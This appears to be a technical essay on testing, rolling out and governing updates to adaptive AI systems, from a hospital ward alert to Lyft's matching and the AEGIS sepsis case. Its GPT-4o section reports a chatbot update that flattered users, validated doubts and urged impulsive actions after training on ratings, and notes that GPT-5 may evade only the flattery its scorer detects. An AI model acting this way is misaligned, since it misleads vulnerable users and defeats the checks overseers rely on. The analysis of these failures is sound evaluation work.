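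The team chose three pairs of thresholds on earlier samples and kept them fixed for the four-month trial. They checked EAGLE's results against full gene sequencing, which the hospital did anyway. On 197 samples EAGLE's AUC was 0.890, against 0.896 on the earlier samples, and half of its results were ready within 44 minutes. Depending on the thresholds, the workflow would have avoided 18% to 43% of rapid tests. These reductions are hypothetical, since the laboratory still ran the tests and no pathologist had to decide whether to trust a score.

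The results were less stable for an LLM system that searches clinical notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, ran it silently for three months on 884 notes. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported events that are real) with recall (the share of real events that it reports):

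F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the retrospective test, F1 for detecting current side effects was 0.92. In silent use, it was 0.72 for current events and 0.79 for past ones. The silent-use figures also cover the cause of each event and how certain the doctor was, so the two measures differ. But the system had scored 0.92 and 0.93 on those tasks for current events, so most of the decline is probably real. Gallifant and colleagues attribute it to new record templates, a wider range of cases and different writing styles, but didn't test these explanations separately.

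### Rehearsing the updates

All these trials tested a fixed version at any one time. A hospital that tested the ward alert only this way would learn about the version nurses will use for the first month, but it would need a separate trial of the process that produces later versions.

The Toronto team came close to a rehearsal when they retrained their model on one silent batch and tested it on the next. The hospital can repeat this every month. At the end of month m, the engineers train a candidate on the records that would have been available by then, leaving out the last four days. They apply the change plan's acceptance rule and run the resulting version, vₘ, silently through the following month. They also keep running the original version, v₀, and compare

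A(vₘ, Pₘ₊₁) with A(v₀, Pₘ₊₁)

where A is the test result and Pₘ₊₁ is the next month's distribution of patients. If the updated versions do no better than the original over several months, the hospital has good reason to lock the model and save itself the work.

Six months of silent running allow only five or six updates. To observe more updates, the engineers can replay two years of old records in monthly batches, which may take only days. Old records are tidier than live ones, so the replay supplements the silent run but can't replace it.

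Someone should inspect every version, including those that the rule rejects, because an average over all versions could hide one bad month. It is useful to check sensitivity in each patient group, the number of warnings per shift and which patients gain or lose a warning after the update. It also helps to train twice on the same batch with different random starting values. If the two candidates disagree on 3% of patients, a similar difference between one month's version and the next may be due to chance.

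The engineers should also plant faults, for example by removing a laboratory value from one batch or marking every late transfer as "stable", to see whether the checks stop the update. They should practise rollback and time it. For features built on LLMs, the rehearsal should include changes to the prompt, the document collection and the provider's model. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists all three as things that change over time.

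### Feedback that a silent trial can't supply

During a silent trial, the alert learns only from decisions it did not influence. This keeps the outcome data free of the warnings' effects, since no patient avoided intensive care because of one. But nurses can't accept or dismiss warnings they never see, so if the hospital plans to train on their responses, the trial provides none of the data it will use for updates after release. Once the alert is released, nurses' actions will also change the outcomes from which it learns. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for predictive models in general.

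Engineers can invent responses, for example by assuming that nurses dismiss a fifth of correct warnings at night, and check whether the updates still work. This tests the update process against a guess about how nurses respond, and the guess may be wrong.

*Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes what it calls a silent deployment at a hospital in Singapore. Five nurses and five junior doctors made their decisions as usual, then put their questions to a chatbot and read its answers. This produced real feedback without affecting the decision at hand, but a doctor who reads a good answer about one patient may treat the next one differently. Only a trial in which staff see its answers before deciding can show how they respond to them during a busy shift.

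### When to move on

The ward alert could leave the silent stage if it meets criteria like these. The figures are illustrative, and the hospital would set its own before the trial.

| Check | Criterion for the ward alert |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The program scores at least 98% of eligible patients, within 10 minutes of new data |
| Accuracy | Sensitivity is above 85% with 95% confidence, overall and for geriatric and surgical patients separately |
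| Calibration | Predicted and observed risks agree near the 20% threshold |
| Workload | Nurses would receive no more warnings per shift than the wards have agreed to handle |
| Timing | At least half of the correct warnings come before staff have recognised the problem |
| Updates | Every accepted version passes inspection, and the checks stop every planted fault |
| Rollback | Engineers have restored an earlier version within an hour |
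| Responsibility | A named clinician and a named engineer have approved the move and listed the remaining risks |

Even a full pass justifies only a cautious first release, because none of these checks shows that patients benefit.

A trial was probably too short if the confidence intervals are too wide to show whether the system met the criteria, or if many of the last predictions still lack outcomes. It may also have been too short if monthly results were still falling when it ended, if it did not cover the winter, or if it ended before the last rehearsed version had been tested on a month of new patients.

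The output may not have been hidden if ward staff could open the scores in another part of the record, or if the people running the trial also treated the patients. The engineers can check the access logs for this. They should also look for changes in care that began with the trial, such as patients getting more blood tests just after the program rates them high-risk than similar patients got before the trial.

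## Widening use in steps

Once nurses can see the ward alert's warnings, its mistakes can affect patients, so the hospital should limit how far a mistake can spread. A cautious rollout starts by giving the output as advice to a few trained operators, then moves to a small random share of users, then to wider groups. The system might act without prior approval only after these steps. Fosset and colleagues propose a similar order for medicine, with a pilot in one hospital, a randomised trial in several, and then routine use under monitoring. They would let a low-risk model that has already performed well in outside tests skip the pilot and the randomised trial.

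### Users, severity and autonomy

The number of users, the severity of the cases and the system's autonomy are separate dimensions, and each affects the expected harm in its own way. Roughly,

expected harm = N × p × (1 − c) × h

where N is the number of cases, p is the chance of a serious error in each, c is the share of those errors that operators catch in time, and h is the average harm from an error that nobody catches. More users raise N, more severe cases raise h, and more autonomy lowers c.

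Suppose the hospital eventually wants the alert to call the rapid-response team, the doctors and nurses who treat deteriorating patients, without waiting for a nurse. A serious error is then a warning that would harm someone if it triggered a call, for example by taking the team away from a sicker patient. (The hospital tracks missed patients separately, through the alert's sensitivity.) If the alert issues 300 warnings a month, 1% of them are serious errors and nurses catch 90% of those, about 0.3 errors a month get through. Extending the alert to six hospitals of the same size raises this to 1.8, removing the nurse's approval raises it to 3, and doing both raises it to 18.

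Widening one dimension at a time keeps these jumps smaller and makes the cause of a problem easier to find. If the hospital adds wards and removes approval in the same month, and harm then rises, it can't tell which change to reverse. The dimensions also interact, since nurses who receive more warnings may check each one less carefully.

| Step | Users | Patients | What the alert may do |
|---|---|---|---|
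| 1 | Ten trained nurses on one ward | Recovering from routine operations | Warn the nurse |
| 2 | All nurses on a few randomly chosen wards | Recovering from routine operations | Warn the nurse |
| 3 | All nurses on every ward | Recovering from routine operations | Warn the nurse |
| 4 | All nurses on every ward | All adults, including those who recently left intensive care | Warn the nurse |
| 5 | All nurses on every ward | All adults | Call the team unless a nurse cancels within two minutes |
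| 6 | All nurses on every ward | All adults | Call the team at once |

In step 5 the alert starts calling the team, which changes what it does, so this step needs a new change plan and another silent trial. The evidence for this step should come from the alert's own errors, counted before any nurse corrects them. If nurses catch 90% of the errors, patients' outcomes under supervision will make the alert look ten times safer than it would be without the nurses.

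Emergency services in Nashville limited the harm an error could do while they added users. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (Chen and Ma, 2026) describes a system in which an LLM plays an emergency caller and the program then marks how well the trainee followed the protocol. The system never handled a live call, and quality-assurance staff checked its marks against the recordings. It started on 18 workstations and reached 190 users within six months. Over the same period, the team also expanded it from 57 types of incident to more than 200 scenarios. Expanding both at once makes a new fault hard to trace, which is tolerable in training but would not be with real callers.

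Chen and Ma also found that early users' complaints need checking. One trainee reported a "system error" after receiving no credit for verifying an address. The recording showed that the trainee had asked for the address but never verified it.

### Comparing versions during the rollout

If the hospital simply switches the alert on, it can't separate the alert's effect from that of a mild winter, so each step should include a comparison. The simplest is an A/B test, which works when the version one person gets doesn't affect anyone else. That is nearly true of two programmers using Composer on separate projects. On a ward, nurses share patients and talk to each other, so a nurse without the alert may hear of a warning from a colleague, and the test will then understate the alert's effect.

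The usual remedy is to randomise whole wards or teams. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) calls this a classical approach to interference (one unit's treatment affecting another's outcome), because it assigns people who interact to the same version. The cost is a larger trial, since patients on one ward resemble each other and each adds less information. With m patients per ward and a correlation ρ between their outcomes, the required number grows by a factor of about

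1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 70 patients per ward, a correlation of only 0.02 gives a factor of about 2.4. Adding wards helps more than running a longer trial on the same few.

In a stepped introduction, every ward eventually gets the alert, but the hospital draws the starting order at random. Wards still waiting serve as the comparison. This design suits a hospital that has already decided to introduce the alert everywhere or can train only one ward at a time. Fosset and colleagues suggest it for a model that engineers have corrected after drift, with separate measures of restored calibration and patients' outcomes. Most patients with the alert come late in the trial and most patients without it come early, so the analysis has to adjust for changes over time. Monthly updates make this harder, because the last wards to start also begin with a newer version. The hospital should either freeze the version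 until every ward has started, or update all active wards on the same day and analyse each version separately.

In an adaptive platform trial, investigators write one protocol that lets them add a new version of the system as another arm, retire an old one, and shift the odds of assignment as results arrive. If one group of patients seems to be being harmed, they can return that group to ordinary care and keep testing the version in others. Fosset and colleagues argue that this design suits medical AI much better than a conventional trial, which often takes years and may end with a result about an outdated model.

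The argument is good, but a platform trial still needs enough patients in every arm. Detecting a rise in missed deteriorations from 10% to 15% took nearly 700 deteriorating patients per version. Testing three versions in parallel would take about 2,100, which the hospital in the example would see in 21 months and a network of twenty such hospitals in about a month. Investigators should also compare versions that ran at the same time, since patients in October may differ from those in March.

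### Lyft's switchback experiment

Sometimes everyone in a city interacts, and randomising people or small groups can't work. Lyft faced this problem when it tested a matching system that learns continuously. Every few seconds, the ride-hailing company pairs waiting riders with free drivers. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe a method that estimates V(s), the amount a driver at place and time s can expect to earn from then on. After each trip, it updates the estimate:

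V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γᵈV(s′) − V(s))

Here r is the fare, s′ is the driver's situation at the destination, d is the length of the trip, γ discounts later earnings, and α sets the speed of learning. Suppose the estimated value at the pickup point is $40, the fare is $20 and the discounted value at the destination is $28.50. The trip was worth $8.50 more than expected, so with α = 0.1 the estimate rises to $40.85. Lyft then chooses the set of matches that adds most to drivers' expected earnings. It can therefore choose a slightly slower pickup if that leaves a driver where riders will soon need one.

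In an A/B test, riders under both methods would share the same drivers. If the new method spread drivers better across the city, riders in the control group would benefit too, and the test would understate the improvement. If it took the best-placed drivers for its own riders, the control group would do worse and the test would overstate the improvement.

Lyft therefore ran a switchback experiment, switching the new method on and off for a whole region at a time. Azagirre and colleagues illustrate the schedule with one-hour blocks. For each pair of hours, a random draw decides whether the new method runs in the first hour, and the second hour gets the opposite. The following week, every hour gets the opposite method, so each hour of Friday evening, for example, runs once under each method. Each region has its own schedule.

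The new method took time to work because it could move drivers only by giving them trips. Most measures took two to three hours to stabilise after a switch. The team discarded data from just before and after each switch, and needed blocks of more than four hours, which was unusually long for Lyft. A week has about 33 five-hour blocks, compared with 168 one-hour blocks, so the experiment must run longer. Lyft ran it across its regions for a month in 2021.

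| Measure | Change with the new method |
|---|---|
| Requests for which Lyft found no driver | −13% |
| Requests that riders cancelled | −3% |
| Completed rides with a five-star rating | +1% |
| Revenue | More than $30 million a year, by Lyft's internal estimate |

Lyft introduced the method everywhere later that year. All but one of the people who report these results worked at Lyft, and they give no margins of error for the changes. Still, the schedule was random and the improvements were consistent. Behdin and colleagues credit them to the system's ability to adapt in use. The experiment can't show that, because it compared the new method with Lyft's older, short-sighted matching and not with a copy of the new method that had stopped learning. Much of the gain may have come from looking ahead.

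*Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) assumes that the leftover effects of the previous version (carryover) fade as exp(−t/τ), where t is the time since the switch. If τ is one hour, about 5% of the effect remains after three hours. Under this assumption, the error of a standard switchback experiment shrinks no faster than 1/∛T as its length T grows. Halving the error therefore requires running the experiment at least eight times as long, whereas an ordinary average of independent results needs only four times as long. Discarding the data collected just after each switch reduces the error considerably. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) warns against making the periods between switches much longer than the carryover lasts. If carryover lasts a minute, hour-long periods waste most of the data the experiment could have collected.

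Switchbacks suit effects that appear and fade within hours. *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2020) points out that slower effects can require a week between switches and stretch an experiment over months, by which time the market may have changed. Lyft could use its blocks to measure whether riders found a car that evening, but not whether drivers would stay with the company for another year. Switchbacks also suit the ward alert poorly, because a patient's outcome can develop over several switches, and nurses who have learned to look for an early sign won't forget it when the alert is switched off.

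*Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) adds that daily or weekly cycles and other changes made at the same time can affect how well a switchback performs. Lyft's reversed second week deals with the cycles.

| Design | When it fits | Main difficulty with an adaptive system |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | One user's version doesn't affect other users | The next update may arrive before slow outcomes do |
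| Randomisation by ward or team | People interact within groups but little between them | Each version needs many groups |
| Stepped introduction | Everyone will get the system, but not all at once | Later groups start with later versions |
| Switchback | Everyone interacts, and effects fade within hours | What the system learned under one condition may carry into the other |
| Adaptive platform trial | Many sites, with several versions worth comparing | Frequent updates leave too few cases in each arm |

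### What a run without errors shows

These designs estimate average effects. Before the alert may call the team on its own, the hospital also needs a limit on rare, serious errors, and a clean record can provide one. Suppose clinicians review n independent warnings and find no serious error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

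(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

So 300 clean cases support a claim that the error rate is below about 1%, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below about 0.1%. A single error among 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. Repeated warnings about the same patient are not independent, so they add less evidence than the same number of warnings about different patients. If reviewers catch only 80% of errors, 300 clean cases support a bound of about 1.25%.

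Now suppose an update arrives after every 300 reviewed warnings, which for the ward alert means every month. After ten months, clinicians have reviewed 3,000 warnings without finding a serious error, which supports a claim of 0.1% only for the average of the ten versions. The newest has only 300 reviewed warnings and could have an error rate of 1% even if the other nine were perfect. The eleventh version, which nurses are about to receive, has none. Unless evidence carries over from one version to the next, the hospital can run the alert for years and never support a claim below 1% for the version in use.

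It could stop updating for ten months or review ten times as many warnings. A service with more users has the same problem if people do the reviewing. Composer gets a new version about every five hours, so a 0.1% bound for each version would require people to review 3,000 cases every five hours.

### Carrying evidence across an update

The best reason to apply evidence from the old version to the new one is that both do the same thing in the same cases. Suppose the engineers have kept the 3,000 reviewed warnings, and all the other patient records from those ten months, out of training. They run the new version on these records. It repeats 2,900 of the warnings, drops 100 and adds another 100. Clinicians need to review only the 100 additions. If they find no serious error, then reviewers have found none in any of the new version's 3,000 warnings, and the bound of 0.1% applies to it as well.

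This saves a lot of work, but it assumes that patients in the next ten months will resemble those in the last ten. Clinicians also have to judge the added warnings from records, without seeing how a nurse or the team would have responded. As with the reference set, trying many candidates on the same records would make the result too optimistic. The method works less well for a chatbot, which rarely gives exactly the same answer twice.

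A good history of updates is weaker evidence because each version counts as only one observation. After ten clean versions in a row, the chance that the next version is bad could, by the same calculation, still be as high as 26% (1 − 0.05^(1/10)), even if a review of 300 cases would always expose a bad version.

Lyft had to rely on its learning process because its estimates change within seconds, so no single set lasts long enough to collect 300 cases. Its experiment tested the rule that produces the estimates. Testing the rule is easier to defend for Lyft than for a large neural network, because the rule and the structure of the estimates stay the same and only the values assigned to places and times change. Azagirre and colleagues rejected a deep-learning version because it was not transparent enough for such a critical system.

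Fosset and colleagues also describe a statistical method, the parametric g-formula, for trials in which the model changes partway through. It estimates what would have happened to the same patients if the original version had stayed in use. This can make a disrupted trial usable, but the estimate depends on correctly modeling how patients' conditions and care develop over time.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

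OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, shows how a rollout can go wrong even when every measured result looks good. The company trained and tested the update as a batch before release, so ChatGPT was not learning from each rating as it arrived. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, it tested many small changes separately, combined them and evaluated the resulting model.

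The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also thought the ratings had probably amplified the increase in sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

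The update then went through the company's review. Offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small share of users given the new model appeared to like it. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that several candidates reached A/B testing. The one that staff called HH stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day.

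OpenAI says that some expert testers who tried the model by hand thought it "felt" slightly off, mainly in tone and style, and that none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. But sources told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a channel to discuss its sycophancy. By both accounts, OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well to it.

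The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Users soon complained publicly about absurd praise. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt (the instructions that accompany every conversation) to reduce the problem, and on Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reports that free users had the earlier version back by Tuesday, while paying subscribers were still waiting.

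Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic, because an older version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it can't have caused all of these, and individual cases can't show how many crises the chatbot caused.

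The rollout expanded to more users and more severe cases at the same time. OpenAI took the model from a small test to a service with about 500 million weekly users in two days, and it had no easy way to exclude severe cases, since the same model answered questions about recipes and about suicide. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people, but if OpenAI had judged each step by the same measures, it would probably have kept expanding.

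### Why the A/B test missed the harm

OpenAI's A/B tests looked at ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Training on ratings can raise all of these in two ways, by making answers more helpful or by making them more flattering. Write Δh for the change in approval that comes from better help and Δf for the change that comes from flattery. The test measures their sum,

ΔR = Δh + Δf

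while the real benefit to users is closer to

ΔB = Δh − kΔf

where k is positive if flattery does harm. Suppose the answers become slightly less helpful, so that Δh is −1 percentage point, but flattery adds 5 points. Approval rises by 4 points although users are worse off. Testing on a million more people would only measure those 4 points more precisely. Meta's chatbot had the same problem when the version that said goodbye for no reason received the most hearts.

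How often people return to an AI system is a poor sign of whether it benefits them. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more.

Small A/B tests also include few of the people most at risk. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test on 10,000 people would include about seven of them, and whatever happened to them would not be visible in an average.

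The blogger Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over its testers' judgment. That seems right, though a company can't block a release every time testers feel vaguely uneasy. OpenAI could have followed up on their concern, probably within days, by having reviewers score a few hundred pairs of answers for flattery without knowing which version each answer came from.

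### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to add an optional "alpha" phase for volunteers, give hands-on testing more weight, improve its offline and A/B tests, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

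OpenAI later started measuring sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, gives GPT-5's main model a score of 0.052 on an offline test, where lower is better, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, a random sample of answers showed 69% less sycophancy for free users and 75% less for paying ones. The April test lacked this kind of measure. However, OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. If the tests score answers the same way, the model may have learned to avoid only the flattery that the scorer detects.

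Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Stanford psychiatrists, working with Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI has since introduced test sets for sensitive conversations, described in an addendum to the GPT-5 card. In the GPT-5.1 card, it made mental health and emotional reliance part of its standard review before release. For GPT-5.5 Instant, it also tested the model in long conversations with simulated users.

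It is harder to tell whether a poor result on these tests would stop a launch. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on OpenAI's offline mental health test than the 3 October 2025 version but better than the August version, and OpenAI released it. GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, though OpenAI describes the difference as not statistically significant. A small decline need not block a release, but a non-significant result doesn't rule out a harmful decline. A fixed margin for acceptable decline, like the one in the ward alert's change plan, would be more convincing.

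OpenAI has announced even small updates, such as one to GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026 that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "Not a huge change" (The Decoder, *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*, 2026). It has done less well at keeping its promise to list known limitations. For the GPT-5.5 Instant update of 28 May 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a more natural style and the removal of a writing tool, but no known weaknesses in the model's behaviour. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes an OpenAI research lead as saying that sycophancy had also improved, without giving a figure.

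User feedback still shapes the product. GPT-5 has a router that chooses between a fast model and a slower one for each question, and OpenAI keeps training the router on users' preferences, their switches between models, and measured correctness. Commercial pressure also remains. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That goal is similar to the measure on which HH had stood out.

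Outsiders can check published scores and release notes, but not whether a tester's doubts have ever delayed a launch. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes how little anyone outside the companies knows about how chatbots behave across hundreds of millions of users. It also cites legal filings against OpenAI alleging that the testing described in the GPT-5 card was badly inadequate. Those are one side's claims, but the company's own documents contain too little detail to confirm or refute them.

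## Accepting updates, watching the released version and rolling back

Once the ward alert is in general use, the engineers must decide each month whether the new candidate is good enough to release and whether the version that nurses already use is still safe. The candidate has never run on the wards, so they test it on stored cases, mainly the reference set. They judge the released version by how it did on this month's patients. A hospital that checks only the candidate may reject a bad update without noticing that the version it kept has also stopped working.

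### Acceptance tests in order

The engineers should first set an absolute floor, a level of performance below which they release no version, however much it improves in other ways. A reasonable floor is what the hospital could achieve without the alert. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of that name for governing updates to medical AI and tests it on a model that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The floor in that test was a sensitivity of 65%, which is about what published reviews report for the early warning scores that hospitals already use.

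A candidate can meet the floor and still be much worse than the version it would replace. The engineers therefore next compare it with a fixed reference, such as the original version run on the same cases. The ward alert's change plan already requires this comparison, with a margin of 2 percentage points.

If geriatric surgical patients are a tenth of those who deteriorate, an overall loss of half a point can hide a loss of 5 points among them. Small groups like this are hard to test. Suppose the reference set contains 100 such patients, and the candidate and the original disagree on ten of them, with each model right on five. The measured loss is zero, but the standard error is about 3.2 points, so the hospital can't rule out a true loss of 2 points or more. It can add more of these patients to the reference set or accept a wider margin for them, but it should choose before seeing the results.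 In the sepsis test, sensitivity differed by up to 12 points between age groups or between the sexes. Afdideh and colleagues call these disparities small, and none of them crossed a fairness threshold, but a hospital might well disagree that they are small.

The last test covers earlier skills, which a model can lose when it is trained on recent cases. The recent data for an alert retrained in August include few winter respiratory patients, so the engineers should test it on last winter's. Systems built on LLMs need a broader version of this test. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes an agent inside a hospital's electronic health record. After each change, the agent writes notes for a fixed set of evaluation cases, and the team scores the notes against every rubric and compares the scores with those of previous versions. Fixed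 cases can't capture live use, so the team also collects clinicians' feedback and monitors technical performance.

### Small losses that add up

The choice of reference version matters more as updates accumulate. If an update may score up to half a point below the reference, comparing each update with a fixed version limits the total loss to half a point, while comparing it with the previous version allows a loss of 10 points over 20 updates.

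Statisticians call this kind of decline bio-creep. The term comes from drug trials, where a new drug may only have to be nearly as good as the last one, so a series of such drugs can end up much worse than the first. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the problem for software updates. They counted an update as acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity fell by more than 5 points and at least one rose.

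In one simulation, each version the developer proposed was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from version to version. Each step met the definition, but after two steps both measures were 1.25 points lower. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better.

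| Approval rule | Final sensitivity when proposals kept getting worse | Final sensitivity when proposals improved and worsened by turns |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, with a limit on errors | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update only with the last approved version allowed bio-creep. Comparing it only with the first version prevented bio-creep but lost later gains, because an update could undo most of an improvement and still beat the original. Only the strictest rule did well in both simulations.

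Under that rule, a candidate must prove acceptable against each approved version, starting with the oldest, and is rejected at the first comparison it fails. The rule also limits the expected number of bad approvals. In these simulations, the limit was 0.2 over a window of 15 updates. Each candidate's tests use up part of this allowance, which becomes available again when those tests leave the window. Spread evenly, the allowance permits a little over a 1% chance of a bad approval at each update. A variant that adds to the allowance whenever a version proves superior performed about the same.

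The ward alert's plan compares each candidate only with the original and the current version, so it has the weakness found in the second simulation. If sensitivity rose from 90% to 95%, later updates could lower it in small steps to just above 88%, as long as false warnings kept falling. Adding a comparison with the best version so far would stop the decline at about 93%.

Strict testing delays improvements. In a simulation where the developer retrained the same model on more and more data, accepting every update gave an average sensitivity of 92.2% over the run. The strictest rule averaged 82.5%, although its final sensitivity was nearly the same. Comparing each update only with the last approved version averaged 84.0%, so even this less strict test caused most of the delay.

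The error limits also depend on stationarity, as *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out. When Feng and colleagues varied which of two versions was better over time, the strict rule approved versions that looked good only at that moment. Its average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating. They suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with an automatic rule handling the updates in between. This seems sensible for the ward alert too, though its calibration could drift enough to need a review sooner.

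Bio-creep can happen even when the developer isn't proposing bad versions on purpose. In a second test of AEGIS, Afdideh and colleagues retrained a model that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans. They scored it with the Dice coefficient, which measures how well the model's outline overlaps an expert's and is 1 for a perfect match. The score on the reference set reached 0.742 at the seventh update, and AEGIS rejected the next five versions because they all scored lower. The team then examined what would have happened with a tolerance of 0.019. If the reference score had stayed at 0.742, only the first of the five would have passed. If it had been reset to the score of the latest approved version each time, all five would have passed, and the score would have fallen to 0.698.

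### How a reference set goes wrong

A fixed comparison depends on the quality of its cases, and it becomes less reliable as those cases are reused. Suppose the engineers try 20 candidates that are all as good as the original, and each disagrees with it on 45 of the 1,000 deteriorating patients in the reference set. Each measured difference then has a standard error of about 0.67 percentage points, and if the 20 results were independent, the best candidate would look about 1.25 points better than the original by luck. Over time, the engineers also learn which kinds of change score well on these patients, so the set gradually becomes a kind of training data.

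Feng and colleagues avoid this by testing each candidate only on patients whose data arrive after the developer proposes it. They also mention methods from machine-learning competitions for ranking many entries on the same test data, but those can't evaluate an update that uses an input missing from the old cases. Testing on new patients is slower. For the ward alert, a check on the reference set could rule out poor candidates quickly, and a short silent run could then confirm the one that remains.

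A reference set can also become outdated, as the brain tumour test shows. All 200 patients in that set were scanned after treatment. The later training batches came from patients scanned before surgery, and the model's score on those batches rose from 0.84 to 0.93. AEGIS kept rejecting the updates because the score on the reference set was falling. If the hospital still treats both groups, AEGIS was right to reject the updates. If the hospital now scans mostly before surgery, the rule probably kept a model that was worse for most of its patients than the updated one.

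The hospital should therefore add recent cases on a fixed schedule and keep the older ones as a separate test of earlier skills. Once the set changes, the original version's stored score can no longer be compared fairly with an updated version's score. The original version might have detected 90% of deteriorating patients in the old set but detect only 87% in the new one because the new patients are harder to assess. The engineers therefore need to keep the original version working and rerun it on the new set.

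### The sepsis updates in AEGIS

AEGIS combines most of these ideas into a fixed sequence of checks. In the sepsis test, it rejects a candidate with a sensitivity below 65%. It leaves the decision to human clinical reviewers if sensitivity is below 66%, specificity is below 60%, or sensitivity is more than 1.5 points below that of the first approved version. It approves a candidate conditionally, with closer monitoring after release, if 30% to 70% of the monitored inputs have shifted or there is a concern about fairness or explainability. Otherwise it approves the candidate.

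A separate alarm goes off if the released version's sensitivity on new patients falls below 65%, if that version does clearly worse on them than on the reference set, or if more than 90% of the monitored inputs have shifted.

Afdideh and colleagues used public records of 20,336 intensive-care patients from one hospital and kept 4,067 of them as the reference set. They trained a first model and then retrained it ten times, adding a batch of records each time.

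| Iteration | Records added | Sensitivity | Specificity | Inputs that shifted | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 72.3% | 93.3% | 0% | Approve |
| 1–5 | New patients from the same hospital | 74.2–75.3% | 92.6–93.2% | 0% | Approve |
| 6 | Half from a second hospital | 80.9% | 88.1% | 41% | Conditional approval |
| 7 | 3,000 patients from the first hospital | 70.2% | 95.0% | 0% | Clinical review |
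| 8 | 100 patients with extreme distortions | 69.7% | 95.6% | 100% | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | 3,000 patients from the first hospital | 82.4% | 85.6% | 3% | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 records with false labels and added noise | 42.8% | 99.9% | 100% | Reject, with alarm |

The team designed iterations 6 to 10 to produce particular decisions. These iterations show that the rules can lead to each outcome, but not how well AEGIS would handle unplanned faults.

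AEGIS sent iteration 7 to review but approved iteration 8, which is puzzling because iteration 8 had slightly lower sensitivity. Iteration 7 was 2.1 points below the first version and iteration 8 was 2.6 points below. Both drops exceeded the tolerance of 1.5 points, so under the written rule both iterations should have gone to review.

Iteration 8 was above all the absolute thresholds but not all the others, contrary to the article's description of the result. The better explanation is in the methods and in a comparison with simpler versions of the rules, where Afdideh and colleagues say that the full system includes a "gold-standard deferral" tied to the alarm, and that iteration 8 would have gone to review without the alarm component. Apparently, AEGIS sets aside the comparison with the first version when the alarm goes off. The main text never defines this deferral, which conflicts with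 the claim that AEGIS evaluates the candidate and the released version independently.

An alarm about the released version should make the hospital more careful about the candidate, since the same bad data may have entered its training. The team argues for such an exception because a problem with the released version gives the hospital more reason to replace it. But AEGIS had tested the candidate on ordinary patients from the reference set, and nothing showed that it handled the distorted cases any better. The last fully approved version, iteration 5, had a sensitivity of 75.3%. Replacing it with iteration 8 would cause the hospital to miss 56 more of every thousand patients with sepsis.

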